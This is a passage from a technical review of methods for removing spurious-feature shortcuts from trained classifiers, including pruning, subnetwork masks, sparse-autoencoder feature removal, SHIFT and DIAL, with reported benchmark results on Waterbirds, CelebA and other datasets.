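The share to delete, which He and colleagues call the erase ratio, is therefore critical. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose gradually until EvA-E had removed about half of the features, then dropped sharply. EvA-E has no unbiased data for retraining, but in the main experiments the researchers chose the erase ratio by accuracy on unbiased data. With a ResNet-18, the results in per cent were:

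| Benchmark | Measure | Ordinary training | EvA-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 81.3 |
| CelebA | Examples that contradict the shortcut | 52.5 | 88.7 |
| BAR | Average | 60.5 | 73.7 |

BAR consists of photographs of six human activities, such as climbing and fishing, with backgrounds that differ between the training and test sets. It has no validation set, so He and colleagues used half of the test set to choose the ratio.

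In another experiment with the coloured digits, the training images were all red zeros and green ones, so digit and colour predicted the label equally well. The validation data therefore determined which feature EvA erased. When the validation labels followed the digit, the resulting network identified the digit correctly 97.3% of the time and the colour 51.5%. When they followed the colour, it identified the colour correctly 98.7% of the time and the digit 52.3%.

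Making that choice takes very little data. With 2,048 biased training images and 16 unbiased ones, EvA-E reached 92.9% on the digits, compared with 57.1% for direct training.

He and colleagues also tested EvA-E without using unbiased data to choose the ratio. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, choosing it by average accuracy on biased validation data gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.8%, 0.8 points less than choosing it by worst-group accuracy on unbiased data. Under the same change, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. This is the best evidence that EvA-E can work without information about the shortcut, although the test still used held-out examples and covered only one benchmark, where the shortcut is easy to learn.

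The theoretical support is weaker. He et al. analyse a linear network with unlimited data, in which the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. They prove that, of two units, the one with the larger contribution from the shortcut has the lower evidence energy with probability above one half. This shows only that the score is better than chance, by a margin that depends on the noise.

On BAR, the correlation between a unit's (negative) evidence energy and how far its activations shifted between biased and unbiased images ranged from 0.34 for diving to 0.73 for fishing. A much cruder score, the unit's average activation, had only slightly lower correlations with the shift. Erasing units by average activation gave an accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 73.7% for evidence energy, so most of the gain on BAR didn't depend on the details of the energy formula.

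### Shortcuts outside the last layer

NeuronTune and EvA only change how the last layer uses the units below it. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found units that encode spurious features in other parts of the network too. In convolutional networks, some units encoded only spurious features and others encoded both spurious and core features. In vision transformers, it was harder to find a clear set of units that encoded only the shortcut, so deleting whole units is likely to be less precise there.

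*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the layers below the last one have stopped representing the shortcut. This matters if someone later fits a new last layer to biased data, for example to adapt a bird classifier to a new region, because the new layer can use any background signal that remains.

### Other signs of a shortcut

A network can also give correct answers by relying on a spurious attribute. *Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples* (Le, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of examples where this happens, finds the units in an intermediate layer that matter most for those examples, and limits the units' influence with a penalty. The method doesn't need bias labels, a balanced held-out set, or training data that contains every combination of class and shortcut.

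The method depends on being able to recognise reliance on a spurious attribute. Relevance propagation can show that the bird classifier uses the background, but the judgement that it shouldn't has to come from another source. Le and colleagues describe their reasoning as "this feature should not be used for prediction". The method is also closer to retraining than to pruning, because it restrains units with a penalty instead of deleting them.

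*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, who also wrote NeuronTune) assumes that a feature is a shortcut if examples from different classes share it and the network predicts the same class for them. For example, waterbirds on water and landbirds mistaken for waterbirds would share the water. The method searches for such features as directions across many units, which suits shortcuts that no single unit carries, and retrains the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the label. It needs held-out examples because the network may have memorised its training data. Duck-like landbirds would mislead it, as they would mislead NeuronTune, because the feature they share with waterbirds is a legitimate one, their shape.

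*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses only the training images. It blurs each one enough to destroy fine detail while preserving broad colours and shapes, and records whether the network's answer changes. Within each class, the images whose answers change form one group and the rest form another. The method then trains a new network in which all groups count equally. This assumes that blurring separates the images by shortcut. For example, the network's answer for a waterbird on land might change because the network had recognised the bird by memorised details. But if blurring mainly separates small birds from large ones, weighting the groups equally will not balance the scenery.

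Another approach, SpRAy, groups training images by their heat maps, in the hope that images classified by their background will form a separate cluster. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that SpRAy's success depended heavily on the dataset and the settings, especially the layer that supplied the heat maps. It sometimes could not find the pattern at all, probably because too few examples went against the shortcut.

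### When the core feature is the simpler one

Suppose a network sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Colour is the core feature and agrees with ripeness 95% of the time on every farm. In the training photographs, one farm packed most of its ripe tomatoes in crates with one logo and most of its unripe ones in crates with another. The logo also agrees with ripeness 95% of the time, independently of the colour. Colour is easier to learn, so the network ends up with

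score = 3 × colour + 2 × logo

where +1 stands for ripe and −1 for unripe. The colour decides every answer, and the network is right 95% of the time.

NeuronTune compares the model's mistakes, which are exactly the tomatoes with a misleading colour, with its correct answers. For unripe tomatoes, the median colour value is +1 among the mistakes and −1 among the correct answers, so colour scores the difference, +2. The logo has a median of −1 in both groups, so it scores 0. NeuronTune therefore deletes the colour and keeps the logo.

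EvA-E reaches the same result using confidence. For ripe tomatoes, the evidence energy is −2.76 for colour and −1.75 for the logo, so EvA-E deletes the colour first.

After either deletion, the network relies on the logo. It is still right on 95% of the training photographs and 95% of held-out photographs from the same farm, so testing it on either set would not reveal the problem. On a farm where the crates are unrelated to ripeness, the original network would be right 95% of the time and the pruned one 50%.

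Lin and colleagues demonstrated this reversal with coloured digits. When colour was the core feature, environment inference did far worse than ordinary training because it had learned to avoid colour. Standard benchmarks seldom include such cases, because researchers choose datasets on which ordinary networks fail, and those networks fail mostly when the shortcut is the easy feature. Good results on Waterbirds and CelebA are therefore weak evidence that a method would keep a simple core feature.

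*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) openly makes this kind of assumption by treating the feature learned in training as spurious. It proposes checking the assumption by collecting data from an environment where the feature's relation to the label might differ, and testing whether it does. For the tomatoes, this could be a second farm with different packing habits. In 20 photographs from that farm, the colour would agree with ripeness about 19 times and the logo about 10.

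## Can a less biased subnetwork be cut out of a trained network?

NeuronTune and EvA score units one at a time, delete some of them and retrain the last layer. Another approach searches directly for a combination of units that works well together. It keeps every weight at its trained value and learns a subnetwork mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which units or weights stay. If the resulting subnetwork relies less on the shortcut, the original network must already have contained a less biased subnetwork.

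### Training a mask

A network with 240 units has 2²⁴⁰ possible masks, a number with 73 digits, so nobody can test them all. Researchers instead train the mask by gradient descent, much as they would train weights. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, do it this way:

1. Give each unit a trainable number m, starting at 0, and multiply the unit's activation by a gate.
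2. Set the gate to 1 if sigmoid(m/τ) is at least 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the gate is open when m is 0 or more.
3. Run a batch of examples through the gated network and compute the loss.
4. Adjust every m to lower the loss, and leave the weights alone.
5. Halve the temperature τ at intervals, which makes the sigmoid steeper, and stop when τ is close to zero.

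The fourth step needs a workaround because a gate jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its true gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to change m. During the backward pass, the straight-through estimator treats the gate as if it had changed smoothly. Other methods open each gate at random with a trainable probability, which gradient descent can adjust.

The choice of loss largely determines what the mask removes. The table gives the average cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, for each possible mask on the bird classifier's shape and background terms. The ordinary loss uses the training mixture, in which 95% of the backgrounds match. The reweighted loss gives matching and misleading backgrounds equal total weight.

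| Terms kept | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.072 | 0.660 |
| Shape only | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Background only | 0.199 | 1.549 |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The ordinary loss is lowest when the classifier uses the shortcut, even though shape alone is enough to classify every photograph correctly. The background makes the classifier more confident on the 95% of photographs where it helps, and this outweighs the mistakes on the other 5%.

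With the reweighted loss, the misleading photographs lower the background's m until its gate closes. The gradients from the two kinds of photograph then cancel, so the gate stays closed. The idle unit's gradient is always zero, so its gate stays open. This mask therefore removes the working shortcut and keeps the idle unit, whereas ordinary pruning does the reverse. Adding a penalty on open gates would remove the idle unit as well.

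### Earlier masks and their data

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* that biased networks still contain unbiased subnetworks. In their test on coloured digits, they searched for the subnetwork's mask using data distributed like the test images. This can show that a good subnetwork exists, but a developer who only has biased data could not find it this way. Their practical method, modular risk minimisation, can learn the mask from the training data, but it then retrains the subnetwork from its initial weights, so the result is no longer part of the trained network.

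Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, found that this method gained almost nothing. When 1% of the training digits contradicted the colour shortcut, it reached 80.4% on balanced test images, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. To explain this, they analyse a linear classifier with one core feature that is always right and many shortcuts that each agree with the label with probability p. They derive an upper limit on the training error, which falls as the following sum grows:

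π_core + (2p − 1) × sum over shortcuts of (α_i × π_i)

Each π is the probability of keeping a weight, and α_i is the size of a shortcut's weight relative to the core weight. With p = 0.95, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.9, so keeping the shortcuts lowers the limit. In test data where the shortcuts are unrelated to the label, p is 0.5 and the factor is zero. Training on more examples that contradict the shortcuts moves p towards 0.5, where keeping them no longer lowers the limit.

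Park and colleagues therefore train a second network to be as biased as possible and treat the training examples it gets wrong as counterexamples to the shortcut. They give these examples extra weight while learning the mask, add a term that draws examples of the same class together, and fine-tune the remaining weights. Accuracy on the coloured digits rose to 96.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.3%. The same procedure without pruning reached 67.9%, so in this case the mask added about 11 points.

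*Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weights frozen but derives the mask from a second, balanced dataset with bias labels. The main test was BiasedMNIST, which puts handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own background colour in, for example, 99% of the training images, and the test colours are random. The full network scored 88.5% and the subnetwork 97.8%.

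De Moura Matos and colleagues later ran the same method on the biased training images. The subnetwork scored 80.6%, worse than the full network's 88.9%. The earlier success therefore depended on the balanced data.

### PruSC and the clusters in a network's activations

Le and colleagues introduced PruSC (short for "pruning spurious correlations") in *Out of spuriousity* as a method meant to work without balanced data or bias labels. It assumes that a biased network produces similar activations for images that share a shortcut attribute. The method therefore records each training image's activations just before the last layer and clusters the images with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

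On CelebA, the researchers measured how pure the clusters were, meaning what share of the images had the most common attribute in their cluster:

| Number of clusters | Purity by hair colour | Purity by gender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 97.8% |

They take this as evidence that the clusters follow gender, the shortcut, more closely than hair colour. But the difference is small, and the high values partly result from the make-up of the data. Le and colleagues list a training set of 74,560 portraits, less than half the usual number, and 96.4% of them show either a blond woman or a man who is not blond. Clusters that followed hair colour perfectly would therefore have a gender purity of 96.4%. A plot of the activations is more persuasive, because it shows young people and people with beards in separate regions within the non-blond class, although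 neither attribute was a training label.

The next step is to choose a mask that breaks up the clusters. PruSC draws a sample of about a tenth of the training images, with equal numbers from each class. It first takes every image that has ended up in a cluster dominated by another class, and then fills the sample evenly from the clusters. From this sample it picks images as anchors. An anchor's positives are images of the same class from other clusters, and its negatives are images from its own cluster, whatever their class. The contrastive loss for an anchor is

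−sum over positives i of log [e^(z·z_i/τ) / (sum over positives of e^(z·z_p/τ) + sum over negatives of e^(z·z_n/τ))]

where z is the anchor's list of activations, scaled to length 1, and z_i, z_p and z_n are those of the other images. The product z·z_i measures similarity and runs from −1 to 1. The loss is low when the anchor resembles its positives more than its negatives.

Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a waterbird on water, the positive is a waterbird on land, and the negative is a landbird on water, with τ = 1. If the network keeps both the shape unit and the background unit, the anchor is equally similar to the other two photographs and the loss is 0.69. Closing the background unit's gate lowers the loss to 0.13, while closing the shape unit's gate raises it to 2.13. The mask can therefore learn to drop the background without background labels.

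This works only if the clusters correspond to the shortcut. Tomatoes would probably cluster by colour, the simple core feature, and the same loss would then favour removing colour.

PruSC adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary loss and a penalty on open gates. After training the mask, it fine-tunes the remaining weights on the sample for a few passes. The table compares it with retraining only the last layer, either on the same sample or on data with balanced groups, which requires bias labels. Worst-group accuracy in per cent was:

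| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer, same sample | PruSC | Last layer, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7 | 67.7 | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| Skin lesions | 34.4 | 48.8 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 85.6 |

The skin-lesion result is notable because the worst group, malignant lesions with a coloured patch, does not occur in the training data. Le and colleagues made test images for it by adding patches to pictures of malignant lesions. For Waterbirds, they suspect the small sample left out details needed to tell the bird species apart.

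PruSC also helped with several attributes at once. In the same CelebA task, accuracy on blond people with beards rose from 37.5% to 92.2%, though the test set contains only 64 of them.

The gain depends heavily on fine-tuning. Le and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CelebA with a smaller network:

| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network, unchanged | 50.2% |
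| Mask only, no fine-tuning | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuning only, no mask | 78.9% |
| Mask without the contrastive loss, then fine-tuning | 41.8% |
| Mask with the contrastive loss, then fine-tuning | 89.6% |

The mask alone did slightly worse than the full network, but using it as a starting point for fine-tuning added nearly 11 points. Le and colleagues conclude that a trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only invariant features, but this experiment doesn't show one that works without fine-tuning.

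### BISE

De Moura Matos and colleagues designed Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE) to find a subnetwork that works without fine-tuning. BISE learns one gate per unit using only the original training images, but its main version also needs an additional bias label for each image.

BISE changes the loss in two ways. First, it gives more weight to images that contradict the shortcut. With C classes and a share ρ of matching images, the weights are

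matching image: 1 / (C × ρ)

contradicting image: (C − 1) / (C × (1 − ρ))

For ten digits and ρ = 0.99, these weights are 0.101 and 90, so one contradicting image counts as much as 891 matching ones. The matching images then make up a tenth of the total weight, the same share they would have if the colours were random.

The second change is an auxiliary classifier, an extra output layer that predicts the shortcut attribute from the same activations the main classifier uses. BISE's loss also includes the mutual information between these predictions and the true attribute, which measures how much the predictions reveal about the attribute. Maximizing the auxiliary classifier's error would not be enough, because when there are only two backgrounds, a classifier that is always wrong still identifies the background perfectly.

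The training runs as follows:

1. Train the auxiliary classifier for 50 passes through the data.
2. For each batch, adjust the gates to lower the combined loss, and adjust the auxiliary classifier to predict the shortcut better.
3. After every ten passes, halve τ and train the auxiliary classifier for another 50 passes.
4. Stop when τ falls below 0.001.
5. If an unbiased validation set is available, use the mask that scored best on it. Otherwise use the last one.

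BISE trains few parameters, for example 3,840 gates for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy for CivilComments and accuracy on an unbiased test set for the other datasets, both in per cent, so the CelebA figures are not comparable with PruSC's.

| Benchmark | Full network | Last mask | Mask chosen on validation set | Fine-tuned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
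| BiasedMNIST, 99% matching | 88.9 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| BiasedMNIST, 99.7% matching | 66.1 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| CelebA | 76.5 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 91.8 |
| CivilComments | 59.6 | 67.9 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

On BiasedMNIST and CelebA, frozen subnetworks did much better than the networks they came from, and how the researchers chose the mask made little difference. The choice mattered much more on CivilComments, where the last mask gained 8.3 points and choosing a mask on the validation set added another 12.5, bringing the result to 80.4%. This equals the figure the researchers quote for group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels, but most of the gain came from information outside the training set.

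### Where the gain comes from

De Moura Matos and colleagues also switched the two additions to the loss on and off, using BiasedMNIST with 99% matching images:

| Loss used to train the mask | Accuracy | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 88.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Ordinary, with auxiliary classifier | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Reweighted | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Reweighted, with auxiliary classifier | 96.1% | 20.9% |

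Reweighting accounts for 4.1 of the 7.2 points gained, and it depends entirely on the bias labels. The auxiliary classifier made the subnetwork smaller but hardly more accurate. Even the mask trained with the ordinary loss gained three points, which seems to contradict Park and colleagues' result. But the last row matches the version that used the validation set to choose the mask, so that choice probably improved the results in the other rows too.

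A comparison with simpler pruning rules shows that the gain did not come from making the network smaller. The researchers removed filters from the same network in three orders, without fine-tuning. Accuracy fell quickly with random removal and more slowly with magnitude pruning, which never raised it above the full network's. When they removed filters in order of their learned m, accuracy rose above the full network's and peaked near the threshold BISE uses. Removing more filters reduced it to chance.

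The mask reduced the network's use of colour but did not remove all colour information. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict the background colour from the activations before the last layer, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated. These classifiers were right 97.6% of the time for the full network and 82.1% for the subnetwork, compared with 10% for guessing.

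### Inferred bias labels

BISE can also run without true bias labels. The researchers train a second network for one pass over the same data and use its predictions as the bias labels. They assume that a network learns the shortcut first, so after one pass it will predict the digit that usually goes with the background colour. An image counts as contradicting the shortcut if its true label differs from this prediction.

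On CelebA, this version reached 87.5%, or 85.1% with the last mask, compared with 89.7% with true labels. These figures may be optimistic because they average the three best runs. On BiasedMNIST with 99% matching images, inferred labels gave 95.8%, almost the same as true labels, because the second network's predictions closely followed the colours.

BISE tolerates some errors in the labels. When the researchers replaced some of the true BiasedMNIST labels with random ones, the subnetwork still did better than the full network at every noise level they tried, though sometimes only slightly.

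Consistently wrong labels are more dangerous than random errors. If the core feature is easier to learn, as in the tomato example, BISE would learn to close the gates on it.

### Strong and multiple shortcuts

BISE did not always find a better subnetwork. Corrupted-CIFAR10 consists of photographs in ten classes, each of which usually comes with its own kind of image damage, such as fog or blur. The table compares BISE's last mask with the unit-level mask that Nahon and colleagues learned from balanced data. The two teams trained their own full networks, which had similar accuracies. Accuracy on unbiased test images in per cent was:

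| Matching images in training | Full network | BISE | BISE, fine-tuned | Mask from balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| 98% | 33.4 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| 99% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 | 57.9 |
| 99.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 52.0 |

At 99% and 99.5%, BISE gained nothing on average, and at 99% its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 11.4 points). Yet the balanced data led to subnetworks more than twice as accurate as the full network. Good subnetworks therefore probably existed, but the few contradicting images were not enough to identify them. At 99.5%, each class has only about 25 such images, spread over nine kinds of damage.

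BISE improved accuracy only slightly when the training data contained two shortcuts at once. In Multi-Color MNIST, the colour of the left half of the background matches the digit in 99% of training images, and the colour of the right half matches it in 95%. BISE raised average accuracy across the four combinations of matching and misleading colours from 58.2% to 60.3%. When both colours were misleading, accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 13.7%.

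The mask from balanced data reached 35.9% on that hardest combination. But its accuracy was between 34% and 40% on all four combinations, including the one where both colours match, on which the full network scored 100%. The mask had largely stopped the network from using the colours, and the remaining subnetwork could not recognise most digits.

### Why the subnetwork must already exist

A mask can only remove parts of a network, so it cannot help if the network never learned the core feature.

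In the version of BiasedMNIST where colour matches the digit in 99.9% of training images, only about 60 of the 60,000 images break the pattern. The full network scored 10.0%, no better than guessing. BISE reached 15.7%, and Nahon and colleagues' masks reached about 20% even with balanced data. The failure of both search methods makes it likely, though not certain, that the network contained no good subnetwork. When De Moura Matos and colleagues fine-tuned the BISE subnetwork on the biased training images with the reweighted loss, accuracy rose to 60.5%. The training data therefore contained usable information about the digits' shapes that the original network had not learned.

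Longer training can create the missing features. Nahon and colleagues stopped training a BiasedMNIST network at different points and searched for a mask each time. With 99% matching images, the network learned the colours within a small fraction of the first pass, but no useful subnetwork existed until that pass ended. After ten passes, the full network scored 16.7% and the subnetwork 46.4%. A developer who stops training early to prevent memorisation might therefore leave fewer useful features for a mask to recover.

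Even if a network has learned the core feature, it may have no subnetwork of whole units that isolates it. Deleting whole units could not repair the earlier network, whose mixed units were shape + background and shape − background. Masking individual weights can, by deleting the two connections that carry the background into those units. Both units then equal shape, and the score becomes 2 × shape.

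Nahon and colleagues preferred masks on weights for this reason, but masks on units did about as well in their tests. On BiasedMNIST with 99% matching images, weight masks reached 97.8% and unit masks 97.6%. The unit masks were not confined to the last layer before the classifier, so they could block a colour signal before it mixed with the shape of the digit.

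## What if a person names the feature to switch off?

BISE and PruSC rely on bias labels, or on an assumption about how a shortcut shows up inside a network. A person can sometimes identify irrelevant features with far less work, by looking at what the network responds to and pointing out what has nothing to do with the task. For example, a person can tell that graffiti is not part of a freight car without a new training set, though that judgement is still new information.

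### SpuFix

About 15% of the hummingbird pictures in ImageNet's training set show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) found that ImageNet classifiers label pictures of such feeders "hummingbird" even if the only animal in the picture is a bee.

To find features like this, they split the score of each class into parts. A unit in the last hidden layer contributes its activation times its weight to the score. Across the training pictures of one class, these contributions rise and fall together in certain patterns, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, ranks the patterns by how much of the variation they account for. The score then becomes

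score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

where each α is the amount by which one pattern, or component, raises or lowers the picture's score compared with the average picture of that class. A component is a direction across many units, so it can capture a feature that no single unit carries.

A person looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 classes. For each component, they saw a picture that the network had generated, starting from plain grey, to maximise the component's value, along with the five training pictures with the highest values and heat maps. They marked the component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class, the training pictures consistently contained that thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the list, 322 spurious components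 in 230 classes remained. The generated pictures were legible because the researchers used a "robust" network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. An ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise.

The repair, SpuFix, subtracts the marked components wherever they raise the score:

corrected score = score − sum over marked components of max(α, 0)

The method requires no retraining. To transfer it to another classifier, one looks for the direction in that network that varies most closely with α across the class's training images.

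The researchers tested SpuFix on 100 of the features, using 75 pictures per feature that show the feature but not the class. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a test picture of the class a higher score for that class than it gives one of these pictures. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Classifier | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
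|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Another robust ResNet-50 | 0.651 | 0.764 | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

The gain is large for the two robust networks and small for the more accurate ones. Training ViT-B first on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, which has a separate class for bird feeders, raised its AUC by 0.067, over seven times the gain from SpuFix. The test also somewhat favours SpuFix, because the researchers selected the decoys partly for their high α values, which SpuFix removes. However, some of the lost accuracy was undeserved, because the puck is not visible in many cropped test pictures for the class "puck" and the network had been guessing from the surroundings.

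SpuFix suits features that appear in a minority of a class's pictures, because α measures the departure from the class average. If a feeder adds an amount c to the score and appears in 15% of the pictures, the average already includes 0.15c and the correction removes the other 0.85c. In the three-term bird classifier, the background adds 3 for 95% of waterbirds and subtracts 3 for the rest, which averages 2.7. The correction would remove only 0.3, so a landbird on water would score +0.7 instead of +1 and still be classified as a waterbird.

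### Sparse autoencoders

An earlier study asked people to judge single units of a robust ResNet-50 instead of components, and it missed the hummingbird feeder. The network's last hidden layer has only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, and people labelled some units as core for one class and spurious for another.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this sharing. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations x of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

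x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a direction of length 1, each f says how active that direction is and cannot be negative, and b is a constant. Training minimises

(size of the error)² + λ × (sum of all f)

where the second term pushes most of the f values to zero. The training needs activations from many inputs but no labels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders with 64 times as many directions as the layer had units. Crowdworkers found the resulting features much easier to interpret than single neurons.

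For the earlier pair of mixed units, u₁ = shape + background and u₂ = shape − background, a waterbird on water gives activations of (2, 0). An autoencoder could split these into (1, 1) for the bird's shape and (1, −1) for the water. Deleting the water part leaves (1, 1), and the classifier's score, 2.5 × u₁ − 0.5 × u₂, becomes 2, which comes from the shape alone.

But the penalty favours giving each of the four kinds of photograph its own direction. The autoencoder can do this because each kind activates only one of the two units, and it can then describe each photograph with one feature instead of two. The sum of the f values is then 2, compared with 2.83 when bird and background are separate. A person inspecting the result would find a feature for "waterbird on water" and could not call it either core or spurious. The autoencoder is more likely to separate two features if they are usually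 absent and often occur apart, as words about gender and words about nursing do in ordinary text.

### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in a procedure named SHIFT, for "sparse human-interpretable feature trimming":

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on its training examples would change if each autoencoder feature were zero, using gradients averaged over ten steps.
2. Keep the features with a large estimated effect.
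3. Have a person read the texts that activate each of these features most, look at which words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If desired, retrain the last layer on the same training data.

They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifiers were two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each with a new last layer. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67 features they inspected in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. In the table, "follows gender" is the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, where 50% means gender has no influence.

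| Classifier | Correct profession | Follows gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Pythia, SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia, SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Pythia, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| Gemma, original | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma, SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, SHIFT and retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
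| Gemma, trained on balanced data | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, Marks and colleagues nearly matched the performance of classifiers trained on balanced data, without using any labels that separated gender from profession. A method that used only the labels could not have done this, because "professor" and "man" applied to the same examples in the training set. Retraining on that set did not bring the shortcut back, because the features that carried it stayed at zero.

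The result also depends on where the core features came from. In Kirichenko and colleagues' test with digits and vehicles, the network learned almost nothing about the vehicles when a shortcut predicted the label perfectly. Pythia and Gemma, by contrast, had learned about professions from general text before anyone trained a classifier on top of them.

Deleting neurons worked much worse. People couldn't interpret the neurons, so the researchers used the balanced labels to choose the 55 or 43 neurons most responsible for following gender. Deleting them gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.5% for Pythia and only 5.6% for Gemma, because the same neurons also helped to recognise the profession. Using the balanced labels to choose autoencoder features gave 62.9% and 56.7%, so a person's judgement was about as good as the labels for choosing features.

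However, the people who judged the features had built the training set around gender and knew what to look for. The experiment doesn't show that someone without this knowledge would reject the same features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may disagree, and that anything the autoencoder doesn't capture stays uninterpretable.

### Using 50 labelled pictures

A few labelled examples can identify which features to switch off, so a person doesn't have to inspect them. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the last hidden layer of an image classifier. They label a small set of images by whether each contains the shortcut, then compute how strongly each feature correlates with those labels. They set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, convert the rest back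 into ordinary activations and pass these to the unchanged last layer.

The pictures can all come from one class. With 25 benign skin lesions that have a coloured patch and 25 that don't, a feature that correlates with the marks can't owe this to the diagnosis, which is the same for all 50. Nobody has to find a malignant lesion with a patch, the combination that is missing or extremely rare in training. The table compares this with last-layer retraining on 25 pictures from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy in per cent was:

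| Network and dataset | Unchanged | Features muted, 50 pictures | Last layer retrained, 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5 | 74.3 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 81.8 | 78.4 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 45.6 | 58.4 |

Average accuracy also rose, for example from 82.7% to 90.3% for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. With 200 pictures per group, retraining almost matched muting on the skin lesions for ResNet-50 (73.0%) and beat it for AlexNet. Muting is therefore mainly better than retraining when labels are scarce. Ahsan and colleagues had 800 annotated validation pictures per dataset, so it is unclear whether someone with only 50 would have chosen the same settings. One of those settings, the share of muted features, mattered little, as accuracy barely changed until they had muted over 70%.

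### Describing the shortcut in words

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and written descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that they can compare directly. To classify hair color in a portrait, CLIP picks the closer of two descriptions, such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair" and "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair". A person can therefore also describe the shortcut in words.

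Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a method named DIAL. The user supplies only the names of the shortcut attributes, for instance "male" and "female". CLIP itself sorts the pictures by attribute, and each autoencoder feature gets the score

(average activation with the attribute − average activation without it) × (similarity of the feature's direction to the attribute's description)

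DIAL then removes the highest-scoring directions from the picture's embedding e:

new e = e − λ × (part of e that lies along those directions)

where λ runs from 0 (no removal) to 1 (complete removal). It corrects only pictures whose embeddings look unusual for their predicted class, and it chooses λ without labels. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Test | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
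|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, larger CLIP | 73.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds, larger CLIP | 31.9 | 68.7 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP | 41.4 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 71.9 |
| Skin lesions | 42.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.8 | 48.3 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

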